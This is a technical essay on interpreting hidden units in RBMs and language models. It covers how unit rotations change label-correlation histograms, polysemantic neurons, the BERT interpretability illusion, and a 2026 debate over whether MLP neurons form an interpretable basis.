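Rotating the hidden-unit inputs can change the histogram of their correlations with the label. Suppose 64 inputs are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variance, and one has ρ = 0.8 with the label while the other 63 have ρ = 0. Each of 64 new inputs is the sum of all the old ones, with plus or minus signs, divided by 8. With suitable signs, as in a Hadamard matrix, this is a rotation. Each new input has the same variance as the old ones, because it is the sum of 64 equal variances divided by 64. Its covariance with the label is, in magnitude, an eighth of the informative input's, so all 64 units now have |ρ| = 0.1.

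A single spike at 0.1 has replaced the right tail. Yet the machine generates exactly the same data, and a linear classifier does equally well on both sets of inputs, with R² = 0.64 and, for normally distributed inputs, an AUC of 0.97. One could also rotate the 64 weak units into a single strong one.

The outcome depends on the variances. If the informative input had ten times the standard deviation of the others, the same rotation would leave every unit with |ρ| = 0.63, and the histogram would make it look as if the whole machine were used to represent the label. For Gaussian hidden units, R² is a property of the model, but the shape of the histogram depends partly on which rotation training happened to produce. A penalty on the sum of squared weights favours no particular rotation, because rotation leaves that sum unchanged, whereas a penalty on the absolute weights would favour some rotations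 over others.

### Why two-state units are different

For ±1 hidden units without biases, *Disentangling representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines without adversaries* gives

log P(v) = Σμ log cosh Iμ(v) + constant.

Rotation preserves a sum of squares but not a sum of log cosh terms. Suppose a machine has two hidden units, which receive inputs of 3 and 0 from picture X and 2.12 each from picture Y. The squares add up to 9 in both cases, so a Gaussian machise assigns the two pictures the same probability. A ±1 machine makes Y about 1.8 times as probable as X. Rotating its hidden units by 45 degrees produces a different model, in which X gives the inputs 2.12 and 2.12, Y gives 0 and 3, and X is the more probable picture.

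This effect requires strong inputs. If all the inputs in the example are ten times smaller, the probabilities of X and Y differ by only 0.03 percent, because log cosh x is close to x²/2 for small x. If a machine's hidden units rarely receive strong inputs, they can therefore be rotated almost as freely as Gaussian units.

Where the inputs are strong, the likelihood favours the set of units that fits the data best, without using the labels. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with an RBM with 200 hidden units trained on 0s and 1s. They computed the correlations between the units' inputs over the training images and found two clusters, one for each digit, with about half the units in each. Each unit whose weights they show responds to a stroke that occurs in one of the digits, so it has a meaning that one can describe, but that meaning is a piece of a stroke rather than a whole digit.

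Their second, simpler example uses the Bars and Stripes dataset, whose small images contain either vertical bars or horizontal stripes. To turn bars into stripes, an RBM has to turn off all the units for bars and turn on the units for stripes. Consider an idealized unit whose input is 1 if one particular bar is present and 0 otherwise. If that bar appears in half of the bar images, and half of all images have bars, the unit's correlation with the label "bars" is 0.58. The unit has a very clear meaning, and the correlation is moderate only because the label also covers images without that particular bar.

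### Units that respond to several things

The opposite case is a polysemantic unit, the term interpretability researchers use for a unit that responds to several unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Correlating such a unit's input with a label tests only one of the things it responds to, and the result depends on whether the data contain examples of the others.

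Suppose a unit's input is 1 for cats and cars and 0 for dogs. In a dataset with equal numbers of cats and dogs, its correlation with the label "cat" is 1. With equal numbers of cats, dogs and cars, the correlation is 0.5. The unit is the same in both cases, but its response to cars can't be found from the first dataset, which contains none. This differs from correlation through a third property, where the other property is present in the data.

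*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity is distinct from superposition, which many researchers used to explain it. Superposition is the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. A network may instead have clear concepts along directions that don't coincide with its neurons, as the researcher Neel Nanda points out in a glossary quoted in that post. The 64 rotated units fit this description, since they are all mixtures even though the machine has as many units as inputs to represent.

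### Explanations that change with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how easily researchers can miss a unit's other roles when they inspect it on one dataset. M-BERT, discussed in the previous section, is a multilingual version of BERT. BERT's final layer represents a sentence by 768 numbers, which the researchers call neurons. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through the model and looked at the ten sentences from each source for which a given neuron had the highest values.

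The sentences from the question site Quora that activate neuron 221 most strongly are about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia start with a date and are about a historical event, and those from novels are about characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Any one of these lists, seen alone, would suggest a convincing explanation of the neuron. Across the four sources, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

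They also repeated the procedure with random directions, which are random weighted sums of the 768 numbers. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern for 82 percent of the random directions, 80 percent of the neurons and 14 percent of randomly chosen sets of sentences. So inspecting the top sentences gave no reason to prefer neurons to arbitrary mixtures of them. The researchers attribute the patterns partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster of similar sentences. This cluster is different for each dataset.

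Another test in the study is closer to correlating a neuron with a label. The researchers sorted the sentences of each source into five equal groups by a neuron's value and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. In the novels, this happened for 27 percent of all pairs of a neuron and a word, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. But only 29 percent of these trends ran in the same direction in the Quora questions. About 1.6 percent of all pairs had a steady trend in the same direction in all four sources, far more than the 0.06 percent expected if the trends in different sources were unrelated. Some of BERT's neurons therefore do track the same word across very different texts, but we can't identify these trends from a correlation computed on one source.

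The study examines 25 neurons in detail, all from the final layer. These neurons are also hard to interpret individually, because BERT adds up each of the 768 numbers from the outputs of many units and doesn't pass it through a threshold of its own. As with Gaussian hidden units, this leaves little reason for any one number to have its own meaning. Most later work on language models uses "neuron" for a hidden unit in the MLP layers, which does have such a nonlinearity.

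### The debate of 2026

An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by an activation that depends on the text, to the model's internal state. By 2023 most researchers had given up on interpreting these neurons directly and turned to sparse autoencoders. In 2026 several groups argued that this had been premature. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. They used the neurons to trace which parts of a model cause a given output.

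*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its main evidence for the older view. Its author, Nick Cammarata, had helped to establish that view. In recent language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive, and the essay treats these two "poles" separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main function, another 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

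According to Cammarata, most of what looks like polysemanticity arises as a neuron's role expands during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The essay also reports that the last layer of an image network had seemed almost entirely unreadable, but after ordinary improvements to the network's design, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The network's size and training data stayed the same. In smaller versions of the network, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things.

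The 90 percent figure depends on choices that Cammarata describes, including how to treat weak activations and what counts as one job. Neurons can respond weakly to loosely related material, as when a neuron for the Titanic responds to other voyages and to steam engines. A generous reader can also find a common theme in almost any list, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did with random directions. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the figure is best read as a rough estimate.

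Goodfire's technical companion, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, relies less on such judgements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many small subnetworks, the experts. The researchers ran three kinds of test:

- They set the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.
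- They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest.
- They had AI agents describe neurons in words and checked the descriptions. From a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73 percent of the damage from removing it, measured against the most that one could restore.

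The comparison with random text is fairly easy to pass, because random text will rarely resemble what the neuron responds to. A description that mentions only one of a neuron's two roles would also pass whenever the test excerpts show that role. The simulation test is harder to pass, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that these matter most, since neurons exert most of their influence in the top and bottom 3 percent of their range. They also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

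*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron mixes two unrelated subjects, and an automated description of its activating texts didn't mention "John". In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

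This figure is compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. A neuron always adds the same vector, apart from strength and sign, so its contributions are bound to vary less than the texts that activate it. For the same reason, the figure isn't a stricter version of Cammarata's 90 percent. The result also depends on the Jacobian lens, the tool that translates the vector into words. The lens averages, over many positions in a text, how a change inside the model would affect its output. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, and described an improved version of the lens that mostly discards them.

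In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by inspection and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So a neuron that people can interpret may not contain everything the model represents about a label.

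### Replies to the neuron studies

The first objection was about the choice of texts, as it had been for BERT. Four days after Goodfire's paper, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked which documents the results came from. The post argues that explanations are most valuable in unfamiliar situations and suggests testing them on texts such as gibberish, attempts to break a model's safety rules, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It contains no experiments, so it questions the results without showing that they fail.

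inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, did run experiments, on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9 percent and measured how many of the most active neurons a model has to keep for each token. In each of four families of ordinary models, without experts, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rises.

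| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Goodfire's figure of 7.8 percent of neurons kept also leaves out an expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons, although 12 percent are enough if they are all ranked together.

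Expert neurons look unusually selective, but each expert sees only the tokens that the router sends it. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai had not yet repeated this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

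These results weaken the argument from sparsity more than the claim that single units have meanings. A model that needs 286,000 neurons for one token is hard to understand as a whole, but each of those neurons could still have a single clear role. When the study appeared in late November, inneratom-ai had only announced a test of the 90 percent figure.

### Consequences for input-label correlations

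None of these neuron studies correlated hidden-unit inputs with labels, so we can only infer what they imply for the method. Their separation of a unit's two poles is the most directly relevant, because a correlation coefficient covers the unit's whole range and can mix the roles at its two ends.

Suppose a unit's input is 3 when property A is present, −3 when an unrelated property B is present, and 0 otherwise. A and B never occur together, and each applies to 5 percent of the data. The unit's correlation with A is only 0.73, even though the input is 3 exactly when A is present. If B becomes four times as common, the correlation with A falls to 0.55, although the unit still responds to A in the same way. If A and B are equally common and a single label covers both, the unit's correlation with that label is exactly 0.

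One remedy is to split the input at a value c and correlate the label separately with the amount by which the input exceeds c and the amount by which it falls below it. With c = 0, the upper part in the example has a correlation of 1 with A in both cases. For an RBM, a natural choice is c = −θ, the input at which the unit is as likely to be on as off. The split matters most for ±1 units, because their two states push the visible units in opposite directions. A 0/1 unit that is off adds nothing to the visible units, however low its input.

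The difference between what activates a unit and what it contributes matters less for an RBM, because its weights are shared, than for a language model. In a language model, which of the two the correlation measures depends on the label. The "John" neuron would probably correlate weakly with the label "this text is about the Bible" and more strongly with "the next word is John".

Units in an RBM may also have hidden roles, and the digits would be an easy place to look for them. The RBM in the main digit experiment was trained only on 0s and 1s, so a unit in the right tail might respond to any curved stroke on the left of the image. To check, one could present the other eight digits to the trained RBM and compare the unit's average input for each. If 6s and 8s activate the unit as strongly as 0s do, "zero detector" would be the wrong name for it, although its correlation with the label would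 still be correct for 0s and 1s.
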